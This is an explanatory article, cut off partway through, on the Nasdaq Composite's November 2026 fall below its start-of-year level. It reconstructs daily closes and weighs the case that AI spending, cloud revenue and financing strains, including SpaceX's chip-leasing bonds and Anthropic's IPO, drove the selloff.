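# The Nasdaq's loss of its entire 2026 gain in November 2026

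## How the Nasdaq gained and lost its 2026 advance

On Friday 20 November 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the shares traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange, fell 5.3% and closed below where it had started the year. About six weeks earlier, it had been at a record high, up 18.7% for 2026. Between those dates, investors sold large amounts of AI stocks, the shares of chipmakers, data-center owners, cloud companies and AI developers whose value depends heavily on AI spending. Two days after the fall, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field, was arriving. *Fortune* mentioned both the warning and the fall in one headline.

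Investors and analysts have variously attributed the fall to the AI boom ending, to a panic in a sound market, or to the midterm elections and a leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia. Each explanation has to fit the same dates and closing levels, which the headlines simplified. The day that erased the year's gain was not the worst day of the slide. In November the index spent little more than a weekend below its level at the start of the year, and on 4 December it closed 4% above that level.

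### What the index measures

The Nasdaq Composite, or simply "the Nasdaq", covers several thousand companies. Each counts in proportion to its market value, which is the price of one share times the number of shares. The index's percentage change over a day is therefore a weighted average:

change in index = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the change in one company's share price, and w is that company's fraction of the index members' combined value at the previous close. If a company makes up 10% of the total and its shares fall 14% while all other prices stay the same, the index falls 1.4%. If the company makes up only 0.01% of the total, the same fall lowers the index by 0.0014%, which is too small to show after rounding.

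Nvidia's shares fell 14.01% on 20 November, erasing roughly half a trillion dollars and leaving the company's market value just above $3 trillion, according to *美股收盘* (2026), a closing report from the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 (Cailian Press).

Weights also change automatically as share prices move. If a small company's price doubles while the others stay flat, its weight roughly doubles. A large company's weight would also rise, but by a smaller proportion. A rally in a few very large companies therefore leaves the index more exposed to those companies when their prices later fall. KSL's *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Nvidia and Broadcom as so valuable that their moves can often determine whether the whole market rises or falls.

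An index weighted by value can move differently from its typical member, as two sessions in 2026 showed. On 6 October, when the Nasdaq index set its record, 2,394 shares on the Nasdaq exchange rose and 2,378 fell. The index had 61 members at new highs and 182 at new lows, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). On 4 December the S&P 500, which also weights its roughly 500 large US companies by value, was down 1.5% with an hour left to trade, although more of its members had risen than fallen, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia was down 8.1% at that point.

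The exchange also publishes the Nasdaq-100, a separate index of about 100 of its largest non-financial companies. Its rules limit the weight of the very largest members, so those companies do not always count in proportion to their value. The same very large companies dominate both indexes, so the two usually move together, but not identically. The press calls both "the Nasdaq". Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026) and Baystreet.ca's *Nasdaq Enters A Correction As A.I. Worries Intensify* are about the Nasdaq-100, which is one reason the slide seems to reach the same milestone on two different dates.

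A correction is a fall of at least 10% from a record close, and a bear market is a fall of at least 20%. Hathi and Cherian (2026), in *Nasdaq set to confirm correction as AI spending worries mount*, call the 10% rule "widely considered" the standard, but both thresholds are round numbers with no theory behind them. They apply to closing levels, so a midday fall that reverses before the close does not count. The Nasdaq's record close was 27,599.79, which puts the correction line at 24,839.81 and the bear-market line at 22,079.83.

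Corrections do not usually become bear markets. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade said on 20 November that only 5 of the 15 corrections since 1983 had done so, Cailian Press (财联社) reported.

### The year-to-date sum

An index's year-to-date gain is its change since the last close of the previous year, here 31 December 2025. The Associated Press's daily tally for 19 November, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026), lists the Nasdaq at 23,879.20, up 637.21 points for the year, which implies a 2025 close of 23,241.99. The agency's tally for 25 November, in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), implies the same close, with the index at 23,585.80, up 343.81 points.

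The 25 November tally also fixes the close of 20 November, because it gives the gain for the week so far as 968.07 points. Take that away from 23,585.80 and the result is 22,617.73, the level that 财联社 reported directly on the night. So:

- 19 November: 23,879.20 ÷ 23,241.99 = 1.027, a gain of 2.7%
- 20 November: 22,617.73 ÷ 23,241.99 = 0.973, a loss of 2.7%

The matching figures are a coincidence. By that Friday, so little of the year's gain was left that any fall of more than 2.7% would have turned the year negative, and the actual fall was almost twice that. The published index tracks only prices and leaves out dividends, which would have slightly reduced the loss for anyone who held the shares.

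The other indexes in the tally were still up for the year on 20 November, so the market as a whole had not lost its 2026 gain. By the same subtraction, the S&P 500 was up 0.9% and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, was up 0.2%. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, was up 4.0%.

### The climb to the record

Most of the Nasdaq's autumn losses erased gains it had made since the spring. 财联社 reported that all three major indexes closed on 20 November at their lowest since April. The Nasdaq must therefore have closed even lower at some point in April, so November was not the first time in 2026 that it had shown a loss for the year. It rose at least 22% from that April low to its October record.

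AI stocks produced the rise. The Associated Press says so directly in KSL's version of its 27 November report and in NPR's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026), which also attributes the slide that followed to those stocks. When the Nasdaq jumped 2.26% to a record of 27,122.09 on 21 September, the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) was among the leaders and Intel rose 12.2%, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026).

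The Nasdaq peaked two weeks later, on Tuesday 6 October, when it gained 122.48 points to close at 27,599.79, its second record in a row. The S&P 500 also set a record that day. Six of the "Magnificent Seven", the very large technology companies that investors most associate with AI, rose. The chip designer Marvell gained 5.8% after raising its revenue forecast for 2028. Nvidia's market value was approaching $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).

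Even at its record high, the Nasdaq showed signs of strain. Three times as many of its members were at new lows as at new highs, and Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, global head of equities at the bank UBS, wrote that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed", though she kept a strong conviction in AI's growth. Narrow rallies can run for a long time, and the same figures would have looked unremarkable had the index kept rising. But the narrowness did determine which companies could bring the index down.

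### The fall

The Nasdaq's slide began slowly. On 14 October it lost 1.9% on the US market's worst day since July, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026). On 20 October it closed at 26,424.82, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed on upbeat earnings* (2026), 4.3% below its record but still up 13.7% for the year. Hathi and Cherian write that the Nasdaq lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value in October.

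The end of the month was worse, especially for chipmakers. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, fell 7.2% on Friday 30 October and another 3.4% on Monday 2 November. The Nasdaq-100 fell 1.4% that Monday and entered a correction, according to a Bloomberg report that the economist Menzie Chinn quoted on Econbrowser.

The Composite also entered a correction three sessions later, on Thursday 5 November, after rallying the day before in the wake of the midterm elections. Hathi and Cherian reported it down nearly 4% during trading, at 24,712.60, already more than 10% below its record. Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026) describes the final loss as the biggest drop in 19 months. Together the two reports imply a close of roughly 24,300, about 12% below the record.

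The Nasdaq fell more on 5 November (5.52%) than on 20 November (5.28%), but the later date became famous because the index started that day low enough for the fall to erase its 2026 gain. A 5.28% fall from October's record would have left the index more than 12% up for the year.

The Nasdaq then rose over the week to 13 November, a recovery that most short accounts leave out. It fell on the Friday, a drop that Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops Friday on Nvidia Fallout But Ends the Week Up* tied to Nvidia, and finished the week at 25,136.27, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026). At that level it was up 8.2% for the year and back within 10% of its record, at 8.9% below.

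The recovery probably explains why reports disagree on when the correction began. *U.S. Stocks Plummet As AI Concerts Resurface, Nasdaq Plunges Into Correction Territory* (2026), from the German newswire dpa-AFX, gives 5 November, as do other reports from that day. 财联社 gives the week of 16 November. The index crossed the correction threshold in both weeks. A correction is measured from the record close, and the Nasdaq set no new record between the two crossings, so the correction began with the first. It was the Nasdaq's second correction of 2026, and the Nasdaq-100 was by then in its third, by Baystreet.ca's count.

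The Nasdaq lost the rest of its 2026 gain in the week of 16 November. It fell 706 points over the first three sessions, then 551 on Thursday the 19th, the day the AI developer Anthropic made its stock-market debut, and 1,261 on Friday the 20th, when investors were worried about Nvidia after the departure of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The week's loss was 2,519 points, or 10.0%. The index had lost almost as much, 2,464 points, over the 28 sessions from its record to 13 November. Because the second half of the fall was so much faster, an explanation of the first half does not necessarily apply to it.

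Troise and Veiga (2026), in *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026*, reported that the S&P 500 fell 3.7% on Friday and entered a correction, closing more than 10% below its record of 6 October. The Nasdaq-100 lost 5.61% and entered a bear market. The Composite closed 18.1% below its record and would have needed to fall another 2.4% to enter one.

These are the closes in order. Where a row covers several sessions, the change is the total for all of them.

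| Date | Close | Change | Since 31 Dec 2025 | From the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2025 | 23,241.99 | | | |
| 21 Sept | 27,122.09 | +2.3% | +16.7% | |
| 6 Oct (record) | 27,599.79 | +0.4% | +18.7% | |
| 20 Oct | 26,424.82 | −0.02% | +13.7% | −4.3% |
| 5 Nov | about 24,300 | −5.5% | about +4.5% | about −12% |
| 13 Nov | 25,136.27 | −0.9% | +8.2% | −8.9% |
| 16–18 Nov | 24,429.89 | −2.8% | +5.1% | −11.5% |
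| 19 Nov | 23,879.20 | −2.3% | +2.7% | −13.5% |
| 20 Nov | 22,617.73 | −5.3% | −2.7% | −18.1% |
| 23–24 Nov | 23,733.53 | +4.9% | +2.1% | −14.0% |
| 25 Nov | 23,585.80 | −0.6% | +1.5% | −14.5% |
| 27 Nov | 24,129.50 | +2.3% | +3.8% | −12.6% |
| 30 Nov–3 Dec | 24,773.02 | +2.7% | +6.6% | −10.2% |
| 4 Dec | 24,186.78 | −2.4% | +4.1% | −12.4% |

Reports from the same evening sometimes differ slightly in their closing figures. For 27 November, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) gives the S&P 500's close as 7,298.34 and the Associated Press gives it as 7,297.49, though they agree on the Nasdaq. Hathi and Cherian give the Nasdaq's record close as 27,599.89, a tenth of a point above the figure in both reports from 6 October. None of these differences is large enough to change a percentage in the table.

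### The rebound and the index's level in December

The Nasdaq Composite needed a rise of 2.8% to get back above its starting level for the year, and it almost certainly had that by the next close, on Monday 23 November. The Nasdaq-100 rose more than 6% that day in a relief rally set off by news of Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). AI stocks slipped on Tuesday, but the Composite still ended the day up 2.1% for the year. At closing prices, therefore, the loss for the year lasted from Friday afternoon to Monday afternoon.

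The rest of the week was erratic. On Wednesday 25 November the S&P 500 fell as much as 3.2% before recovering to end 0.3% lower, and the Nasdaq finished down 0.6%. After the Thanksgiving holiday the Nasdaq rose another 2.3%, bringing its gain for the week to 6.7%. Even so, Reuters reported that both indexes were on track for their worst November since 2008. *Stocks wrap up negative November on a positive note* (Revell, 2026) reports that the major indexes rose again on the 30th, the month's last session.

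By Thursday 3 December the Nasdaq was within 67 points of rising back above its correction threshold. On Friday 4 December it fell 586.24 points, or 2.37%, to 24,186.78, amid reports of weak revenue at OpenAI and a 7.81% drop in Nvidia, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The Nasdaq still ended the week up 0.2%, while the S&P 500 finished less than half a point from its level a week earlier.

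At its 4 December close, the Nasdaq was 944.79 points, or 4.1%, above where it began the year. It has not recovered for someone who bought in early October, since it would have to rise another 14.1% to reach its record again. One more fall like that of 5 November or 20 November would put the index back below its starting level for the year.

### Why the Nasdaq-100 shows a better year

The Nasdaq-100 closed at 27,065.43 on 30 November, up about 7.2% for the year, according to the Nasdaq data that EconoTimes used. Five days earlier, the Associated Press had the Nasdaq Composite up 1.5% for the year. The two indexes share their largest members, so a gap of nearly six percentage points looks like a mistake in one of the figures.

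About two thirds of the apparent gap between the Nasdaq-100's gain for the year and the Composite's arises because the two figures are from different dates, and the market rose in both sessions between them. On 27 November alone, the Composite went from 1.5% up for the year to 3.8% up. Removing the Nasdaq-100's 1.27% gain on 30 November puts that index at about 26,726 on 27 November, 5.9% above its starting level for the year of roughly 25,250. The gap on 27 November was therefore about two points.

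The two-point gap between the indexes was once larger. EconoTimes puts the Nasdaq-100's October peak at 31,361, which would be 24% up for the year, while the Composite was up 18.7% at its own record. The Nasdaq-100 then fell further. (The article describes the 30 November close as about 13% below the peak, but its figures work out to 13.7%.) A 20% fall from the peak would take the Nasdaq-100 to about 25,090, slightly below where it started the year, which fits the report that it also lost its entire 2026 gain on 20 November. It seems to have ended that day only around 1% down for the year, against 2.7% for the Composite. The Nasdaq-100 was therefore in a bear market and the Composite was not, even though the Nasdaq-100 was having the better year, and a reader could have seen correct reports of either for "the Nasdaq".

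The remaining two points are harder to explain. The thousands of companies in the Composite but outside the Nasdaq-100 may have done worse as a group than the hundred or so inside it, as the many new lows on the day of the record suggest. If so, it was not simply because small companies had a bad year, since the Russell 2000 was up 9% for the year on 25 November, six times the Composite's gain. The limit on the largest weights may also contribute, because it makes the largest companies count differently in the two indexes.

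## The case that the AI boom is ending

On the day the Nasdaq lost its gain for the year, Richard Saperstein, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Treasury Partners, told CNBC that the stock market "is going through an AI repricing". He blamed slower construction of data centers, fewer sources of money for AI projects, and slower growth in technology companies' earnings. If he is right, AI companies have spent more than they can earn back, and investors began to act on that in November.

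Michael Antonelli, a market strategist at the broker Baird, shares the worry but does not go as far as Saperstein. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) includes remarks from both. Antonelli thinks investors are giving up the idea that AI companies can spend without limit and hold up the stock market by doing so, but he does not think the bull market that began in October 2022 is over.

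### Spending has overtaken cash flow

Four companies do most of the building. Their capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets) goes mostly to data centers and the chips in them. *Q3 2026 Breaks CAPEX Records* (2026), from Platformonomics, a blog that tracks this spending, puts the total at more than $210 billion for the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for all of 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion.

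Three of the four companies had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning they spent more on running costs and capital expenditure combined than customers paid them, according to Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business report on the October earnings.

| Company | 2026 spending, forecast in January | 2026 spending, forecast in October | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
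| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | −$33.5bn |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn | $170bn | +$18.6bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn | −$26.1bn |

Until this year, the largest technology companies could pay for their capital projects with cash from their operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (2026) adds Oracle to the four and finds that the five spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026. Their operations brought in a record $542.9 billion, $14 billion less than they spent. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. Capital spending had never before exceeded operating cash flow in the data, which start in 2011.

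This is the strongest fact in the bearish case, but it has caveats. By Platformonomics' count, the four companies still had a combined surplus of $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September, though that was down 70% in a year. Alphabet's deficit for the quarter included a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of inventory for the AI chips it sells. Companies also pay for data centers up front and collect revenue from them for years, so even a successful building program would go through a period of negative cash flow. However, S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, expects six big AI spenders (the five plus SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, which would leave them relying on outside money for a long time.

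Share prices may have been slow to reflect any of this. Mark Schilsky, a technology specialist at JPMorgan, told 24/7 Wall St. that investors care "so much more about EPS than FCF" (earnings per share than free cash flow). The cost of building reduces earnings only gradually. Alphabet spreads the price of a server over six years, so $60 billion of servers bought today lowers its profit by only about $10 billion a year. A company can therefore run out of spare cash while its profits still look healthy, and the charges from several years of building then add up.

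The October forecasts did not show Saperstein's slowdown in construction. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered data-center capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. Alphabet and Amazon said they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Platformonomics says the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year. At that point, investors were still only expecting a slowdown, because they thought politicians would limit data centers or lenders would stop financing them.

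### What AI earns

The companies' best answer is strong demand. In *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, Chittum (2026) called AI demand "hot" and the spending on it "monstrous", and both descriptions are equally well supported. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, which rents out computing power, brought in $46.0 billion in the third quarter, up 39%, its fastest growth in almost five years. Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to about $33.2 billion, and Google Cloud grew 103% to $30.7 billion. Together the three took in about $110 billion, up 56% from roughly $71 billion a year earlier.

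AWS also turned 39% of its revenue into operating profit, and Google Cloud 36%, after deducting depreciation on their equipment.

Some evidence suggests that demand still exceeds supply. Microsoft would have spent more in the quarter if its suppliers had delivered on time. It has $677 billion of signed contracts that it has not yet booked as revenue, 73% more than a year ago, and it expects Azure's growth to speed up slightly. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and that Amazon can fund its spending plan.

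Some of the cloud companies' largest customers are AI developers, which pay for the computing they rent partly with money from investors. This is the part of the bearish case that is hardest to dismiss, because the cloud companies' revenue depends on their customers being able to keep paying.

OpenAI is the main example. Its annualized revenue (one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that *Fortune* relayed in December. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in about $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

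Two flat months are too few to establish a trend, and they followed very fast growth. The report of them also came out after 20 November, so it cannot have caused that day's fall. Axios had reported earlier, in October, that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $20 billion lower than the $70 billion many outlets had given in September. The higher figure had counted sales through partners in full. Investors who had relied on it had a reason to mark down AI shares in the first weeks of the slide.

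Meta has to be judged differently because it earns money from AI mostly by selling more advertising. Meta (2026) reported that its revenue grew 26% to $64.6 billion in the third quarter, while its costs grew 68% and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. Gerut (2026) reported that the company's capital expenditure had nearly doubled.

But most of the drop in Meta's margin came from about $9.9 billion in lawsuit costs, not from AI. Without those costs, operating profit would have risen 11%, according to Yicai, and the margin would have been about 35%. Even then, costs would have grown faster than revenue. Muse, the AI agent that Meta launched this year, is expensive to run, but the company expects to cut that expense to less than a tenth over the next year. It says Muse will be profitable after that, once its revenue has grown.

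### How much revenue would repay one year of building

Arguments about whether AI spending is "too much" often compare it directly with AI revenue, which is misleading, because a company that buys a server this year can earn from it for several years. A fairer comparison asks how much extra revenue a year's spending has to bring in, each year, for as long as the equipment lasts. The answer depends heavily on assumptions. These are reasonable ones:

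- The four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their forecasts.
- Servers and networking equipment account for 65% of that and last six years. Both figures are Alphabet's, as Platformonomics quotes them.
- Data centers account for the other 35% and last 20 years. Alphabet gives a range of seven to 40.
- Investors require a return of 10% a year.
- Out of every dollar of revenue, 60 cents remain after electricity, staff and other running costs, but before the cost of the equipment. This one is a guess. AWS and Google Cloud keep 36 to 39 cents after the cost of equipment, so the figure before it has to be a good deal higher.

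The yearly payment that returns an investment I over n years, with a return of r, follows the same formula as a mortgage:

payment = I × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

For r = 10%, the fraction comes to 0.2296 over six years and 0.1175 over 20 years. So:

- servers: $474.5 billion × 0.2296 = $109 billion a year
- data centers: $255.5 billion × 0.1175 = $30 billion a year
- revenue needed: ($109 billion + $30 billion) ÷ 0.60 = about $232 billion a year

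That is the revenue the companies need on top of what they would have earned without the 2026 spending. OpenAI's entire annualized revenue is about a fifth of it. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumptions | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| As above | $232bn |
| Required return of 12% instead of 10% | $249bn |
| 40 cents left per dollar of revenue instead of 60 | $347bn |
| Servers last three years instead of six | $368bn |

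The useful life of the chips matters far more than the cost of capital. New AI chips are often much faster than the previous generation and use less power for the same work. If customers stop paying well for three-year-old chips, the companies need almost 60% more revenue to break even on the same spending.

Excluding Meta, which does not depend on renting out computing for its income, the other three companies plan to spend about $590 billion. On the first set of assumptions, that requires $187 billion of new yearly revenue. Their cloud businesses bring in about $440 billion a year at the third quarter's pace, so they would have to grow by about 43%, compared with 56% over the past year.

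On these numbers, the 2026 spending more than pays for itself. The calculation probably overstates the revenue needed, because Amazon's total includes warehouses and some of the new servers only replace old ones. But if the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, in the same proportions, the three clouds will need another $256 billion of yearly revenue, which is 41% growth from a much larger base. Amazon therefore needs to come close to Jassy's forecast of more than 40% growth for two years. At 20% growth, the companies would cover less than half of what the 2026 spending alone requires. If servers last three years, they would need 68% growth to cover the 2026 spending.

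The case that the AI boom is ending depends on how long cloud revenue can grow by 40% or more a year and how long the chips keep generating income. Nobody had new evidence on either in the week of 16 November. The October earnings were relevant to cloud growth, and they were good.

### Prices compared with the dot-com boom

People who say AI is a bubble often compare it with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s. By the usual measure, share price divided by yearly earnings per share, the largest spenders on AI are much cheaper than the leading companies were then. Alphabet's shares closed at $279.84 on 30 October. It earned $2.12 a share in the third quarter, after an $8.7 billion loss on its investments. Analysts had expected $2.97. The closing price was 33 times a year's earnings at the reported rate, or 24 times at the rate analysts expected. In March 2000 Cisco, which sold networking equipment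 for the internet, traded at well over 100 times earnings.

However, earnings make a company in the middle of a building program look stronger than it is, because most of the cost has not yet been deducted from them. Microsoft was worth $3.875 trillion on the same day, or about 52 times its annualized third-quarter free cash flow. Alphabet had no free cash flow, so the same ratio can't be calculated for it.

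The closer parallel may be the telecom companies of the same period, which borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable. They were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but it grew too late for many of them. Their lenders and shareholders lost a great deal of money on networks that other companies later used at a profit. Strong demand for AI computing does not rule out the same result, particularly for companies that build with borrowed money.

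### Which companies depend on lenders

Microsoft was the only one of the four large cloud and advertising companies whose cash from operations still covered its building in the third quarter. Even so, on 29 October it priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large profits outside AI and can slow their building if borrowing becomes too expensive.

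AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no such profits, so they depend on investors. Anthropic's first public credit rating, in October, was BB+, one step below investment grade, according to a headline in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 (Sing Tao). *SpaceX looks to $40 billion debt raise to buy chips* (Hoffman, 2026) places SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, between the two groups. Smaller companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which own data centers and rent out the AI chips in them, are among the financially weakest.

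The evidence that lenders are growing reluctant comes mainly from one deal. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's debut, Saturn Funding Trust sold $32 billion of bonds to buy Nvidia chips for SpaceX. According to 星島日報's *SpaceX發行320億債券* (2026), the trust, which is managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo, leases the chips to SpaceX for about five years and uses the rent to repay bondholders. The debt stays off SpaceX's balance sheet, which helps the company keep its investment-grade rating, but SpaceX has to keep paying rent even if the chips break down.

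Lenders demanded a high yield despite that guarantee. The largest part of the sale, $25.2 billion, yields 8.259%, which most reports round to 8.3%. That was 2.3 percentage points above the average investment-grade bond yield that day, according to 财联社's *华尔街官宣迄今最大GPU租赁融资，就算是SpaceX也得支付“AI溢价”* (2026). A smaller part, due in 2031, yields 7.666%.

SpaceX had found it much easier to borrow in June, when investors placed $89 billion of orders for a bond sale of up to $25 billion, as Stanciuc reported in *SpaceX draws $89 billion in demand for its debut bond sale* (2026). Those bonds later fell sharply in price. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said the losses had left many of its clients doubtful about the new deal, and the sellers offered a high yield to win them over. By late October the extra cost of SpaceX's debt had reached about two percentage points, which Semafor's *AI fears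 add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (2026) attributed to fears about AI.

The strain could spread through higher borrowing costs. An investor who can earn 8.3% from SpaceX, with guaranteed rent, will want more than that from CoreWeave or Nebius. Some of their planned data centers would then not make enough to cover the interest, and the companies would cancel them. They would order fewer chips, so Nvidia and other chipmakers would sell less. If used chips also fell in price, lenders would lose some of their security on existing loans and charge still more for new ones.

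A rise of two percentage points in interest rates would hardly matter to Microsoft, but it can have a large effect on a small company. If a company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it in equal installments over five years, it pays about $250 million a year at 8% and about $264 million at 10%. If the chips bring in $270 million a year after running costs, the higher rate reduces what is left for shareholders from about $20 million a year to $6 million.

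Luke Lango, who edits an investment newsletter, made this argument on 20 November. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he took SpaceX's higher yield as a sign that the "capital spigot" was closing for weaker borrowers such as CoreWeave and Nebius. His inference is plausible, but it draws a conclusion about CoreWeave and Nebius from the terms SpaceX got.

The timing does not help the case much either. On 22 October, four weeks before the sale and with the Nasdaq still well up for the year, *SpaceX $40 billion debt deal gets pricey as AI fears spread* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) reported an expected rate of about 8.3%. The later collapse in share prices did not push the rate any higher. This does not show that lenders stayed calm, because investors had already committed to $26 billion of the bonds and only the last $6 billion went on sale on 19 November. The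 yield is best read as a price from October, and it shows that lenders had become warier of AI well before the worst of the fall in shares.

Investors were also still lending. The whole financing, including bank loans and riskier notes, came to about $44 billion, and the sellers enlarged it because investors wanted more than they had planned to offer, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). The asset managers BlackRock, Goldman Sachs Asset Management and KKR committed money early. The remark about strong demand comes from Apollo and Goldman Sachs, which arranged the deal and would probably have said so regardless, but the deal did raise the money. Saperstein's "reduced funding sources" is too strong for this deal, in which funding cost more but was still available.

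Lower chip sales would take time to appear. The SpaceX financing will pay for about $47.3 billion of equipment, which Nvidia and others start to deliver in January. By the end of September, Alphabet alone had signed commitments to buy $924 billion of goods and services, including equipment, stock and energy. Such contracts protect suppliers for a while, but they make the eventual losses larger if demand disappoints, because the buyers cannot easily back out.

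The amount the industry still has to raise might justify more worry. 星島日報 reported that Mr. Goodwin, co-founder of the credit fund Diameter Capital Partners, told a conference that week that companies need about $1.5 trillion to buy chips for their AI expansion. Raising that much would take more than thirty deals the size of SpaceX's, each at whatever rate lenders want at the time.

### Anthropic's share sale

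Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on Wednesday 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had expected. It also enlarged the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million, as Krudy reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026).

Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion. The company sold about 956 million shares for $79.4 billion, and existing shareholders sold the other 23 million or so, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026). It was the largest IPO ever by initial proceeds, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. SpaceX's total later rose to $85.7 billion when its banks sold extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

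Anthropic's valuation at the offer price is $1.5 trillion in most headlines and $1.414 trillion in *Fortune*. The higher figure is "fully diluted", so it includes shares that Anthropic has promised to employees and others but not yet issued. *Fortune*'s figure presumably leaves them out. A company worth $1.5 trillion would need a profit of more than $60 billion a year to match Alphabet's multiple of 24 times earnings. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes" and that there were too many unknowns, including how big the market is and how well Anthropic can defend its place in it. Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, was cautious for a more general reason, arguing that investors can often buy a company's shares on better terms long after its IPO.

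The first two days of trading proved both of them right about the short term, at least for anyone who bought at the wrong moment. On Thursday the shares briefly reached $115.10, 39% above the offer price and enough to value the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at $97.17, still up 17%, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). On Friday they fell 8.5% to $88.91, which was still 7% above the offer price but left anyone who had bought at Thursday's high with a 23% loss.

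Those who think the boom is ending argue that a sale like Anthropic's does harm in itself, because investors have a limited amount of money for AI. To buy $81 billion of Anthropic, they say, investors had to sell other holdings, probably stocks such as Nvidia and Broadcom. 星島日報 similarly wrote that markets might not be able to absorb so much AI fundraising.

The first day fits this well. Anthropic rose 17% on Thursday while the Nasdaq fell 2.3%, as one would expect if investors were selling other technology shares to buy Anthropic. The index had also fallen in the three days before, when buyers might have been raising cash.

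Anthropic's share offering doesn't explain Friday's fall well. The Nasdaq fell more than twice as far as it had on Thursday, even though buyers in the offering had committed their money two days earlier. Anthropic's own shares also fell, and the chipmakers AMD and Micron each dropped more than 13%. Investors bought US government bonds instead, and the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from 5.04% to 4.93%. So on Friday investors were moving money out of AI stocks in general, including Anthropic's.

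The IPO also raised too little to explain the losses. Nvidia alone lost half a trillion dollars of market value that day, six times what the IPO raised. Forced selling can lower the value of all of a company's shares, including those nobody sells, so $81 billion of sales could erase more than $81 billion of value. But even if each dollar of sales had erased five dollars of value, the total would have been about $400 billion, less than Nvidia's loss.

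In June, SpaceX sold $85.7 billion of shares and, within days, $25 billion of bonds, or $111 billion in all. In the week of 16 November, Anthropic's shares and the SpaceX bonds came to $113 billion. The Nasdaq never closed as low during June's sales as it did on 20 November, and it then climbed to its October record. This suggests that sales of this size are not enough to sink the market by themselves.

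The argument is more convincing over a longer period. Between July and November, Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $190 billion by selling shares and debt. Over the first nine months of the year, the five largest spenders also bought back $68 billion less of their own stock than a year earlier, which removed almost as much demand for AI shares as Anthropic's IPO absorbed. More shares may come onto the market, since Anthropic's seven founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and charities usually sell the shares they receive. All of this could weigh on AI stocks for months or years, but it would not easily explain a fall of 5.3% in a day.

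## The case that investors panicked in a sound market

Chris Larkin of E*Trade wrote on 20 November that the economy and company fundamentals were solid and that the day's fall looked "highly sentiment driven". If he is right, AI companies were worth about as much that evening as they had been a few weeks earlier, and their share prices should recover once investors calm down.

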